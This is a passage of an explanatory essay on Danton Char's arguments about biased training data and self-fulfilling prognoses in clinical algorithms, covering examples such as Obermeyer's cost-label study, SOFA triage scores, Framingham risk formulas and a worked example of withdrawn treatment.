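# Danton Char on biased data and self-fulfilling prognoses in clinical algorithms

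## What Char argued, from 2018 to 2026

Danton Char is a pediatric cardiac anesthesiologist and bioethicist at Stanford University and its children's hospital. He studies the ethical problems that come with new technology at the bedside, from genomic testing to machine learning, according to his Stanford Medicine profile, *Danton Char*.

Char's best-known contribution to the debate about AI in medicine is *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, a short article from March 2018. In it, Char, Shah and Magnus (2018) warned that software that learns from hospital records could reproduce the unequal care those records describe, and could turn doctors' past decisions to stop treatment into apparent proof that a condition is fatal.

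### Labels, deaths and decisions

A machine-learning model learns from past cases, called its training data. Suppose a hospital wants a prognostic model, which estimates how likely a patient is to have a given outcome, to predict death within 30 days of admission. Engineers collect earlier patients' records (age, diagnoses, blood tests, scans) and attach a label to each, which is the result the model should learn to predict, in this case whether the patient died or survived. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit the labels about as closely as they can. The model can then use a new patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient will die within 30 days of admission.

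In this procedure, a patient who died on full treatment and a patient who died an hour after doctors switched off the ventilator are both labeled "died" in the training data. Engineers can add a field for the decision to stop treatment, if the hospital recorded it, but they still won't know what would have happened if treatment had continued.

Withdrawal of treatment, an ordinary practice in intensive care, means stopping life-sustaining treatment such as a ventilator, usually because doctors and family expect a poor outcome. *Genomic intensive care* (Wilkinson, Barnett and colleagues, 2015) puts deaths at about 5% of infants admitted to newborn intensive care, most of them after a decision to withdraw or withhold treatment. Clinicians and families base that decision on the infant's chance of survival and on how long, and in what condition, the child would live, so a prediction usually comes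 before a death in these units.

### The 2018 article

Char wrote the three-page article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine who works on predictive models, and David Magnus, then director of the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics. It is a perspective piece with no original data. Much of it concerns profit motives, confidentiality, and what doctors owe patients when software is used in the consultation, and the argument about bias and prognosis takes up three short paragraphs.

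Char and colleagues start from the observations that "Health care delivery already varies by race" and that algorithms pick up the biases of the data they learn from. They had no medical example of an algorithm that discriminates by race, so they used software that advises judges on sentencing by predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, which ProPublica reporters had investigated in 2016. The nearest medical case they had was the poor fit of heart-risk estimates from the Framingham Heart Study to nonwhite populations. They therefore argued by analogy from the courts to medicine, saying only that similar biases could "inadvertently" find their way into health care algorithms.

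Some gaps in the data are easy to find. A developer can see, for example, that a genetic study included few or no people from a given population. Discrimination in the delivery of care is subtler, and Char and colleagues thought it harder to anticipate and therefore harder to keep out of a model. They noted that clinicians already consider neurodevelopmental delay and certain genetic findings when they ration scarce resources such as organs for transplant. A chart may show that a child with such a delay died without receiving a heart, but it will seldom show whether the delay was the deciding factor.

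They then turn to prognosis. If clinicians always withdraw care from patients with certain findings, such as extreme prematurity or a brain injury, machine-learning systems "may conclude that such findings are always fatal." Every patient in the training data who had the finding is labeled "died," so the model that fits the labels best will give the next such patient a probability of death near 100%. That forecast is correct for a hospital where doctors withdraw care from these patients, but it may be badly wrong for patients with the same finding whom doctors go on treating.

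The article discusses racial bias and the withdrawal of treatment together, but they are different problems. If doctors have treated Black and white patients differently, comparing the two groups may reveal it. No such comparison is possible when doctors have withdrawn treatment from everyone with a certain injury. Even if they acted humanely and without prejudice, the data would include no survivors to show that the prognosis could be wrong.

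Char and colleagues presented all of this as a possibility and did not claim that a clinical algorithm had already learned a false lesson from withdrawn treatment. They also conceded that machine learning might reduce disparities, if builders designed algorithms to compensate for known biases or to show where research was missing. That concession does not cover the biases nobody had anticipated, which were their main worry. Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner (2020), in *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*, later raised this concern about computer scientists' attempts to correct models for unfairness by calculation. Such corrections assume that one knows where the bias arises and why, and a wrong assumption can introduce new biases.

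In interviews that year, the three authors emphasized different concerns. Magnus told The Stanford Daily that he worried most about bias that developers build in on purpose, and imagined an algorithm that allots intensive care beds by insurance status. Char, interviewed by Vesely for *Ethical questions journalists should consider when reporting on AI in health care*, began with biased data and then discussed opaque models, designers' motives and the doctor's duty to the patient. As a medical example of a motive problem, he described algorithms that developers were starting to offer, which predict at admission whether a patient will die within 30 days. Patients in their last month are expensive to treat, so a hospital could use the forecast to save money, but doctors could also use it to find those patients early and look after them better. Char said the technology was being adopted at "breakneck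 speed" and complained that it had arrived without validation.

None of them opposed such models in principle. Shah was helping lead a Stanford pilot of an algorithm that predicts which patients need a palliative care consultation. Magnus described it as an example of careful design because physicians and designers were working on it together (Hannon, 2018, *Researchers say use of artificial intelligence in medicine raises ethical questions*).

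### How the loop closes

A self-fulfilling prognosis is a prediction that changes treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. The 2018 article refers to self-fulfilling prophecies but explains only how a model can learn from withdrawn treatment to rate a condition as fatal. In remarks to The Stanford Daily, Shah described how doctors then act on the prediction. If doctors never treat a kind of patient with "disease X", an algorithm that learns from those records will predict that people with disease X always die. Doctors who use the prediction to decide who is worth treating will decide against treatment every time, and so, Shah said, "We run this risk of never bothering to consider the alternative option."

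Two years later, Char and colleagues described the full self-fulfilling loop in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. In their account, clinicians "routinely" scale back or withhold treatment for certain severe injuries and progressive conditions, and machine-learning systems classify those conditions as "nearly always fatal." A tool built on that classification then makes clinicians even more likely to withhold treatment, which leaves less opportunity to improve outcomes.

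The change from "always" to "routinely" matters because doctors who always withdraw treatment cannot withdraw it more often, whatever prediction they see. If they withdraw it from most patients, a prediction can still endanger the few they would otherwise have kept treating.

How often the loop repeats depends on the software. The 2020 paper distinguishes locked models, which don't change after release, from continuously learning ones, which update using data from the patients they are used on. A locked model passes on past decisions, while one that keeps learning would also learn from deaths that its own forecasts had helped cause. In either case, the loop depends on clinicians acting on the score, which Char and colleagues judged likely but did not test.

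They placed the loop within a wider scheme that follows an application from conception through development, calibration and implementation to evaluation and oversight, with questions for each stage:

- At conception, developers should declare what the tool is for and who stands to gain from it. (Michael Abràmoff, one of the authors, disclosed that he founded and runs the company Digital Diagnostics.)
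- Development is where bias in the training data gets in, and the self-fulfilling prognosis with it.
- Calibration usually means a check that predicted rates match observed ones. In the 2020 paper it also takes in the choice of how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer missed cases, which the authors regard as a value judgment.
- Once the tool is in use, somebody has to keep checking that it stays accurate across hospitals, races and years, and that staff have not put it to uses nobody intended.

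One unintended use they foresaw was improving a hospital's death statistics with a mortality model. In *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*, Char later quoted someone who had received a similar request. Colleagues wanted to know which patients had 24 hours or less to live, so that the hospital could keep them under observation without admitting them, and their deaths would not be counted. The speaker was disgusted. It is unclear from the quotation whether anyone went ahead.

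### The same reasoning in health insurance

Char and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, lead the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI, which examines individual AI tools proposed for Stanford's hospitals and draws on a panel of patients (Stanford FSI, *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*). In a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article with Artem Trotsyuk and Abdoul Jalil Djiberou Mahamadou, they extended the argument to insurers' use of AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a policy brief by the same four (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), followed in February.

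Their subject is utilization review, in which American health insurers decide whether to pay for what a doctor recommends. The most contested part is prior authorization, where the insurer has to approve a treatment beforehand. In a 2024 survey of large insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI for some purpose and 37% used it for prior authorization.

A tool trained on an insurer's past decisions uses those decisions as its labels. Mello and colleagues warn that it will treat historical denials as "true" signals of what was appropriate, and so entrench errors it might have corrected. Those errors may be numerous. One study found that patients and doctors won nearly 82% of their appeals against denials by Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans. But few people appeal. If an insurer denies 1,000 requests and 82 of 100 appeals succeed, its records still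 hold 918 denials, 900 of which were never tested on appeal. The 82% rate cannot be applied to those 900, since people presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, but it would be surprising if all 900 were sound.

A self-fulfilling loop can also form in insurance appeals. Some tools predict whether an appeal will succeed, and may base the prediction on the insurer's past decisions. If an insurer has usually refused appeals, new ones look unlikely to succeed, and if doctors' offices therefore don't file them, the denials stand. Mello and colleagues see this as a perverse incentive for insurers to keep denying. Char's lab has direct experience with such tools. The ethics reports on Stanford HEAL-AI's *Resources* page include one on language models that estimate the odds of overturning a denial and draft the appeal letter.

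In one way, the problem is easier to see in insurance than in intensive care. A model trained to predict denials is predicting insurers' decisions, which don't directly measure medical need, whereas a death is a fact whatever decision came before it. A successful appeal also puts a mistaken denial on record, but no such correction is possible after treatment is withdrawn.

In line with this diagnosis, the brief proposes requiring insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional judges the harder ones without an AI summary that recommends denial. Automatic approval could still handle many requests. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, from Stanford Health Policy, reports that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023.

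Outsiders cannot tell whether AI has made wrongful denials more common, because insurers have not released the data that would settle the question. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Mello said AI could make things worse "or at least replicate a bad human system."

### Whether algorithms add anything new

If a tool merely replicates a bad human system, it is fair to ask what the tool has added. Doctors' prognoses are already self-fulfilling. A physician who thinks a brain injury is hopeless advises the family to stop the ventilator, the patient dies, and the physician is a little surer the next time. Char can hardly deny this, since his feedback loop starts with it. Chen and Verghese (2020), in *Planning for the Known Unknown*, an editorial on the *American Journal of Bioethics* paper, observed that clinicians cannot guarantee fairness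 or truth either, and that machine learning "simply mirrors our behavior." They also saw some use in this mirroring. Amazon scrapped a program for screening job applicants because it had learned to disfavor women, and the failure arguably exposed a bias already present in the company's hiring.

Char concedes part of this in the 2020 paper, which finds "no sound reason" so far to regard medical machine learning as exceptional. It also questions the habit of judging a machine's error more harshly than an equal error by a person.

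In reply, Char and colleagues argued in the 2018 article that doctors increasingly work in shifts, and fewer of them follow a disease from its first appearance to its final outcome. Medical knowledge, they argued, is increasingly held in published literature and the data that health systems capture, and less in clinicians' experience. They warned that this shared electronic record could gain "an authority that was perhaps never intended," because doctors might come to rely on it to diagnose patients and choose treatments, when it was meant only to support their own judgment.

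The reply is stronger when we consider that disagreement among doctors keeps any one doctor's private pessimism in check. If one doctor stops treatment on the third day and another waits two weeks, colleagues hear about it when some of the second doctor's patients live. A single model used on every ward could reduce that disagreement, leaving fewer survivors to show that the model was wrong. It could also spread the habits of the hospital that supplied the data to hospitals that never shared them. Char and colleagues do not make this argument explicitly, but Chen and Verghese come close when they write that automation has "an amplifying effect" on whatever people are already doing.

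All of this assumes that clinicians defer to the software, but Char's papers offer little evidence that they do. The 2020 paper reports that people outside health care who challenged an algorithm's recommendation often had to bring far more evidence than the recommendation itself rested on, but its source is a newspaper essay. The insurance brief raises the concern that reviewers who read an AI-written summary will have the "right" answer in mind before they open the file. This is plausible, but the brief doesn't measure the effect. The harsher judgment of machine error could make clinicians less deferential, since a doctor who distrusts the software may disregard a score that predicts a poor outcome.

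In 2018, Shah advised treating an algorithm's output like a laboratory result, to be interpreted in context, and leaving the decision to doctor and patient. That advice is difficult to follow with a forecast of death, because the doctor would need to know how the earlier patients died and whether anyone had kept treating them, and a percentage alone doesn't include that information.

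## How clinical data pass unequal care on to algorithms

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unequal treatment by an algorithm that disadvantages one group of patients. Clinical data can cause it in three ways: some people may be missing from the training data, the label may measure something other than what the hospital wants to know, or the records may be complete and correct but describe unequal care. The 2018 article covered people missing from the data and unequal care, but not labels. The best-documented case was traced to a label a year later.

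It matters which of these problems is present, because people usually ask for more data as the remedy. Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, interviewed 72 people who develop, sell, regulate or use medical AI. One developer said, "we need more data, and more of the right data." More records can add people who are missing from the data, but they can't correct a badly chosen label or undo the unequal treatment recorded in them.

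### People missing from the data

Char's medical example in 2018 was the Framingham Heart Study. Since 1948, researchers have followed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to learn who develops heart disease, and have used the results to build formulas that estimate a person's risk from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Researchers chose these factors and weighted them with conventional statistics, not machine learning. But the original participants were white and mostly middle class, and a formula fitted to one population by either method can misjudge another.

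The Framingham formulas misjudge some groups more than others. *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (2001) applied them to 23,424 people in six other studies. The formulas worked reasonably well for Black and white men and women, but overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Char's phrase "nonwhite populations" is therefore rather broad, at least for this test. The repair was also fairly simple. Researchers recalibrated the formulas for how common heart disease and its risk factors were in each population, which largely removed the errors.

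The study that Char and colleagues cited suggests that recalibration may not always be enough. In *Race/Ethnic Differences in the Associations of the Framingham Risk Factors*, Gijsberts, Groenewegen and colleagues (2015) pooled data on 60,211 people. With every ten years of age, the rate of heart attack and stroke rose by a factor of 1.89 among white participants and 1.52 among Black participants. A formula that uses the white figure for everyone can be right about Black patients' average risk but still underestimate it for younger patients and overestimate it for older ones.

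Either way, the solution is to collect the same measurements and outcomes from the people left out, since enrolling more residents of Framingham would not have helped. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations come from 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested the equations on 361,778 patients in Northern California and found that they predicted disease of the arteries better than the previous American equations, both overall and within racial and ethnic groups.

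Calibration still differed between groups. Yan and colleagues measured it with a slope that is 1.0 when predicted and observed rates match. For all cardiovascular disease, the slope was 1.16 among Black patients, whose risk the equations underestimated, and 0.84 among Asian patients, whose risk they overestimated. The Asian figure combines groups with quite different slopes, including 0.99 for patients of Indian origin and 0.73 for those of Chinese origin. A developer who checks that a dataset has enough "Asian" patients could still miss these differences.

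Machine-learning models have the same weakness. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for predicting acute kidney injury that was built from the records of 703,782 adults. The model performed worse for women, who made up 6.38% of the patients it learned from.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to identify the patients who need this help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained on, and the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers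 seldom get.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Cost was a reasonable stand-in for illness, since sicker people need more care and insurers record spending precisely. The programs were also partly meant to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' costs and health. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients were automatically selected for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood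 pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than white patients with the same score.

The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insured people can still lack the transport or time off work to see a doctor, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Suppose a white patient will cost $10,000 next year and a Black patient with the same illnesses will cost $8,200. Even with perfectly accurate forecasts, a program that takes everyone above $9,000 would admit the white patient but not the Black patient, who would have to become sicker to qualify.

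To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but the 46.5% figure did not come from a rebuilt algorithm.

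Changing the label had a smaller effect than that, but still a large one. The researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data and varied only what the models predicted. The share of Black patients in the top 3% was 14.1% when the models predicted total cost and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the original bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, this label removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

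The manufacturer's check is also good evidence that more data would not have helped, since a model given more examples of cost gets better at predicting cost. The bias was still there in the manufacturer's national sample, which was about 70 times the size of the hospital's.

### Accurate records of unequal care

Now suppose nobody is missing and the label is exactly right. Two groups of 1,000 patients each have equally severe cases of the same pneumonia, and intensive treatment lowers the chance of death from 30% to 10%. Doctors give it to 900 patients in group A and to 600 in group B. In group A, 90 treated and 30 untreated patients die, which is 12% of the group. In group B, 60 treated and 120 untreated patients die, which is 18%.

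A model trained on these records will estimate the risk at 12% for group A and 18% for group B, and both estimates will be well calibrated. Training on ten times as many records would give the same estimates with a smaller margin of error. The difference comes entirely from who got the treatment, but in the model's output it looks like a difference between the patients themselves.

The effect on group B depends on how the hospital uses the score. If high-risk patients get extra attention, as in the program Obermeyer studied, the inherited difference helps group B. If the hospital is short of beds and reserves them for patients likely to survive, group B patients, who already received worse care, are also less likely to get a bed.

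Chen and colleagues point out that 75% of Black women in the United States give birth in hospitals that serve mostly Black patients, which have higher rates of maternal complications than other hospitals. A model trained on birth records would correctly predict more complications for Black mothers. Some of the excess probably comes from the hospitals and some may come from differences in the mothers' health on arrival, but the complication rate alone can't separate the two. Chen and colleagues also cite a large study of laboratory tests in which information about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. A model will use whatever predicts the label, including signs of how doctors were already treating the patient.

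Deleting race from a model's inputs often fails to correct for unequal care. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, compare two diseases to explain why. American doctors are much more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients with symptoms of a mood disorder than in white patients with similar symptoms. A model trained on those diagnoses would presumably reproduce the disparity, since unequal care has corrupted the labels it learns from. Even without a field for race, the model could infer race from a ZIP code. But lupus, an autoimmune disease, is more common in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent, and a model that ignored ethnicity might miss it in the patients most at risk. Where the cause of a disease is poorly understood, it may be impossible to say whether a difference in the records reflects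 biased diagnosis or a real difference in how common the disease is.

### Severity scores and the rationing of intensive care

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American states wrote or revised rules for rationing intensive care in case beds and ventilators ran out. Many ranked patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives up to four points for poor function in each of six organ systems. A lower total indicated a better chance of survival and gave a patient higher priority. SOFA, like the Framingham formulas, is not machine learning, but Char's concern still applies because the score turns clinical data into a forecast of death that people may act on.

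Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested the score on 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals, using records from before the pandemic. One set of rules, developed in Pennsylvania, gave patients who scored below 6 first claim on a bed. In that group, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died, so the score overstated Black patients' risk relative to white patients'. Miller and colleagues calculated that in a severe shortage the Pennsylvania rules would wrongly give Black patients lower priority in 2,601 of 16,688 stays, or 15.6%.

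The figure of 2,601 wrongly delayed patients is probably too high. The researchers got it by relaxing the cutoff for Black patients until admitted Black and white patients had the same average death rate, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients next to the cutoff. In the researchers' own data, among patients who scored 6 or 7 and so just missed first priority, 9.4% of Black patients and 11.1% of white patients died. That gap is real, but much smaller than the figure of 2,601 suggests. At scores from 9 to 11, Black patients died slightly more often than white patients, though that difference could be due to chance.

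Other studies are consistent with Miller's main result. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two other scores consistently predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. Age may be part of the explanation, because SOFA ignores it and the Black patients in Miller's study were nearly eight years younger on average. But adding age helps only a little. In the validation group of *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, 12.0% of Black patients died, while SOFA alone predicted 13.6% and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%.

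GOSSIS-1, a newer severity score built from American, Australian and New Zealand data, fared better, but in a much weaker test. In *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning*, Hochheiser, Klug and colleagues (2025) had five small teams spend two days looking for bias in the score. None found a clear case, although three flagged differences in calibration between groups. Only one team ran any statistical tests, so we can conclude little about whether the score is fair.

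The evidence doesn't show that SOFA's error came from unequal care, though Char's argument would be stronger if it did. In the pneumonia example, the undertreated group dies more often than equally ill patients elsewhere, whereas at most SOFA scores Black patients died less often than white patients. One possible cause is creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. It tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well, so Black patients get more points for the same kidney function. Another possible cause is that doctors had limited treatment for more of the white patients, but the difference in deaths remained when Miller and colleagues looked only at patients on full treatment. They did not establish the cause.

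### Language models

A language model learns from a vast amount of text, so its biases are harder to trace to a source. Chen and colleagues mention an early example in which models trained on scientific articles completed templates of clinical notes about violent patients. The models filled in "hospitals" for white patients and "prison" for Black patients.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. They wrote each case in 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version left out the patient's identity, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or rich. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment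 for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as physicians thought warranted. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled as high-income.

Because only the label changed, the label must have caused the difference. Most studies of bias in medicine can't establish cause. The models were biased toward unnecessary intervention for some patients and too little testing for others. Newer models have since replaced the nine in the study, and its rates may not apply to them.

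A model could pass this kind of test and still be unfair. The cost algorithm would have passed because it never received the patient's race, but it was biased because of what it predicted. Conversely, a model could fail by mentioning lupus more readily when the patient is Black, even though doing so may be good medicine. Swapping identities is a good way to find stereotyping, but it can't detect a bad label or differences in care that reach the model through other details of the case.

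### Whether algorithms can narrow the gap

Char and colleagues allowed in 2018 that machine learning might help to reduce disparities, and a study of knee arthritis published three years later is a good example. Black patients with the condition report more pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally bad. Doctors could take this to mean that the extra pain comes from somewhere other than the knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested this idea by training a model to predict patients' reported pain directly from the X-ray, without the radiologist's grade. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore corresponded to features of the knee that were visible on X-rays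 but that the grading system missed.

The knee study suggests that bias can arise in radiology, at least where the label is a doctor's grade and the grading system leaves something out. One clinician had told Aquino and colleagues that it could not, because "a rib fracture is a rib fracture." The knee study succeeded by changing the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues had done, and by training on a diverse group of patients, but it did not show that anyone's treatment improved.

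In 2020, Char and colleagues warned that correcting a bias can add new ones if its source is misidentified, but they were discussing a different kind of correction. They objected that many computer scientists had narrowed ethics to "algorithmic fairness," meaning showing by computation that a model does not favor one group over another. They gave no medical example of a correction that had backfired.

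The cost algorithm at least shows how a narrow check can miss the problem. An engineer looking for a race field to delete would have found none, and one who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found them about equally accurate for both groups. Kusner and Loftus argue in *Nature* (2020) that such checks should rest on an explicit model of cause and effect, but concede that a bad causal model can make discrimination worse.

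Miller and colleagues take the opposite view of SOFA. They write that for triage it is "more important to ensure equity than to understand causality," and they found that allowing Black patients two extra points would equalize death rates among those admitted. This approach is appealing in an emergency, when nobody has time to find the cause. But if the whole error comes from creatinine, a Black patient with a perfect kidney score would get a two-point allowance for an error that never affected her, and she might displace a white patient with a better chance of survival. Correcting the kidney component would avoid this, but only if creatinine is the cause. Char and colleagues had this kind of misplaced correction in mind.

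Their criticism is less fair to the work they cite as an example. In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, Rajkomar and colleagues propose mathematical adjustments, but they also say that each has tradeoffs requiring ethical reasoning, and they want marginalized patients involved in the choice. Char himself recommends something similar.

The best argument for the hopeful side may be a screening manager's remark to Aquino and colleagues that algorithms have biases as people do, "but those biases are able to be measured." Nobody can rerun a doctor's judgment on 50,000 patients with a different label. But measuring an algorithm's biases requires access to its training data and label, which most makers of commercial algorithms keep private.

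## How a prognosis can make itself come true

Char also warned about self-fulfilling prognoses, in which a prediction changes treatment and so makes the predicted outcome more likely. A model that learns from patients whose treatment doctors withdrew may underestimate the chance of survival, but the estimate causes harm only if doctors act on it.

In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) lists four conditions that a self-fulfilling prediction must meet. People must find the prediction credible, somebody must act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to that action, and the action must bring about the predicted outcome. Forecasts of death in intensive care easily meet the third condition, because many patients there depend on a machine that doctors can switch off.

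The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used it for predictions that are false until people act on them. In medicine, that would be a poor prognosis that leads to the death of a patient who would otherwise have lived. Mertens also includes patients who would have died anyway, if the prediction determined how they died. This broader definition is useful because once a patient's ventilator has been turned off, nobody can tell whether the patient would have lived.

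### A worked example

Suppose 100 patients come to a hospital with the same finding on a brain scan. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, who all die. They go on treating the other 20, and 6 survive. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A model trained on these records will estimate the chance of survival at 6%. That correctly describes what happens to such patients at this hospital, but it is not their chance of surviving with treatment. Suppose 8 of the 80 would have lived if doctors had continued treating them. Then 14 of the 100 would have survived with treatment, and 14% is the figure doctors and families need.

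Counting only the patients who got treatment does not correct the estimate. It gives 6 survivors out of 20, or 30%, which is more than twice the true figure, because doctors had continued to treat the less ill patients. This is confounding, the distortion that arises when patients who were treated differently also differed in how ill they were. The mistake is common in published models. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

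Now the hospital adopts the model that estimates a 6% chance of survival, along with a rule against treating patients whose estimated chance is below 10%. Doctors treat none of the next 100 patients with the finding, and all of them die. If engineers retrain the model on those 100 patients, its estimate falls to 0%. The table compares this rule with the doctors' past practice and with treating everyone.

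| Of 100 patients | Past practice | No treatment below 10% | Treatment for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get treatment | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Survive | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Die, but would have survived with treatment | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Die with or without treatment | 86 | 86 | 86 |

The rule causes 6 new deaths per 100 patients, because doctors were still saving 6 before the hospital had a model. The other 8 avoidable deaths were already happening. The error comes from the model's estimate, not the 10% cutoff. If the model had given the correct figure of 14%, the same rule would have let all 100 patients have treatment.

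Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so such patients no longer receive it, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO technology may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would not find out. A rule can therefore become self-fulfilling even if it was right at first. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) lists this as a separate mechanism, in which medical progress makes a once-correct clinical choice outdated.

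Once the model in the worked example predicts 0% survival, it makes no more visible mistakes, because everyone with the finding dies as predicted. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that "a history of accuracy seems to commend a predictor."

### Why more records do not help

The first 100 records don't show how many of the 80 untreated patients would have lived with treatment. It could be none or all of them, so the survival rate if all 100 had been treated could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. A million records from the same hospital would leave the range just as wide, because its width is the share of patients who went untreated. Once doctors treat nobody, as in the "always fatal" case Char described, the range is 0% to 100%.

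Economists call this an identification problem, one that does not shrink as the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the missing outcomes, can solve it. They see no sign that current machine learning handles such problems better than people do. In this example, at least, a more advanced model trained on the same records would do no better, because nobody observed the outcomes it needs. Medical knowledge from outside the records can narrow the range, since no doctor would believe that all 80 could have lived.

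Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, consider whether AI could help settle disputes over treatment that doctors think is pointless. They acknowledge that a model might learn from deaths that its own predictions had helped cause, and suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. They accept that this would leave the model with less to learn from.

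In the worked example, if each of the 80 untreated patients counts with weight *w*, the estimated survival rate is 6 / (20 + 80*w*). Full weight gives 6%, half weight gives 10%, and zero weight gives 30%. Getting the correct 14% requires a *w* of about 0.29, but nobody could know to choose that weight without already knowing the correct rate. The method fails completely after the 10% rule has taken effect, because none of the new patients survive and the estimate from their records is 0% at any weight above zero.

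Prince and colleagues aimed only to stop a model from compounding its own errors, and their method can do that. If engineers give no weight to the second 100 patients, the model's prediction stays at 6% instead of falling to 0%. But 6% is below the cutoff, so the hospital still treats nobody. Their other, more promising suggestion is to look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, since those are the outcomes the records lack. Doctors presumably had reasons for making these exceptions, though, so confounding could return.

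A related method treats a patient's outcome after withdrawal of treatment as unknown. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, found that it gave less pessimistic predictions than counting every withdrawal as a true bad outcome, particularly for patients likely to have treatment withdrawn. These predictions may still be wrong, because the method assumes that untreated patients are like treated patients with the same test results. In the worked example, which has no test results to compare, it would again give 30%.

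### Ranking accuracy can rise while patients are harmed

Hospitals often judge a model by its ranking accuracy, or AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the chance that it scores a random patient who lived higher than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed that AUC can improve because patients are dying.

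Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it was helping and is still treating patients who don't benefit.

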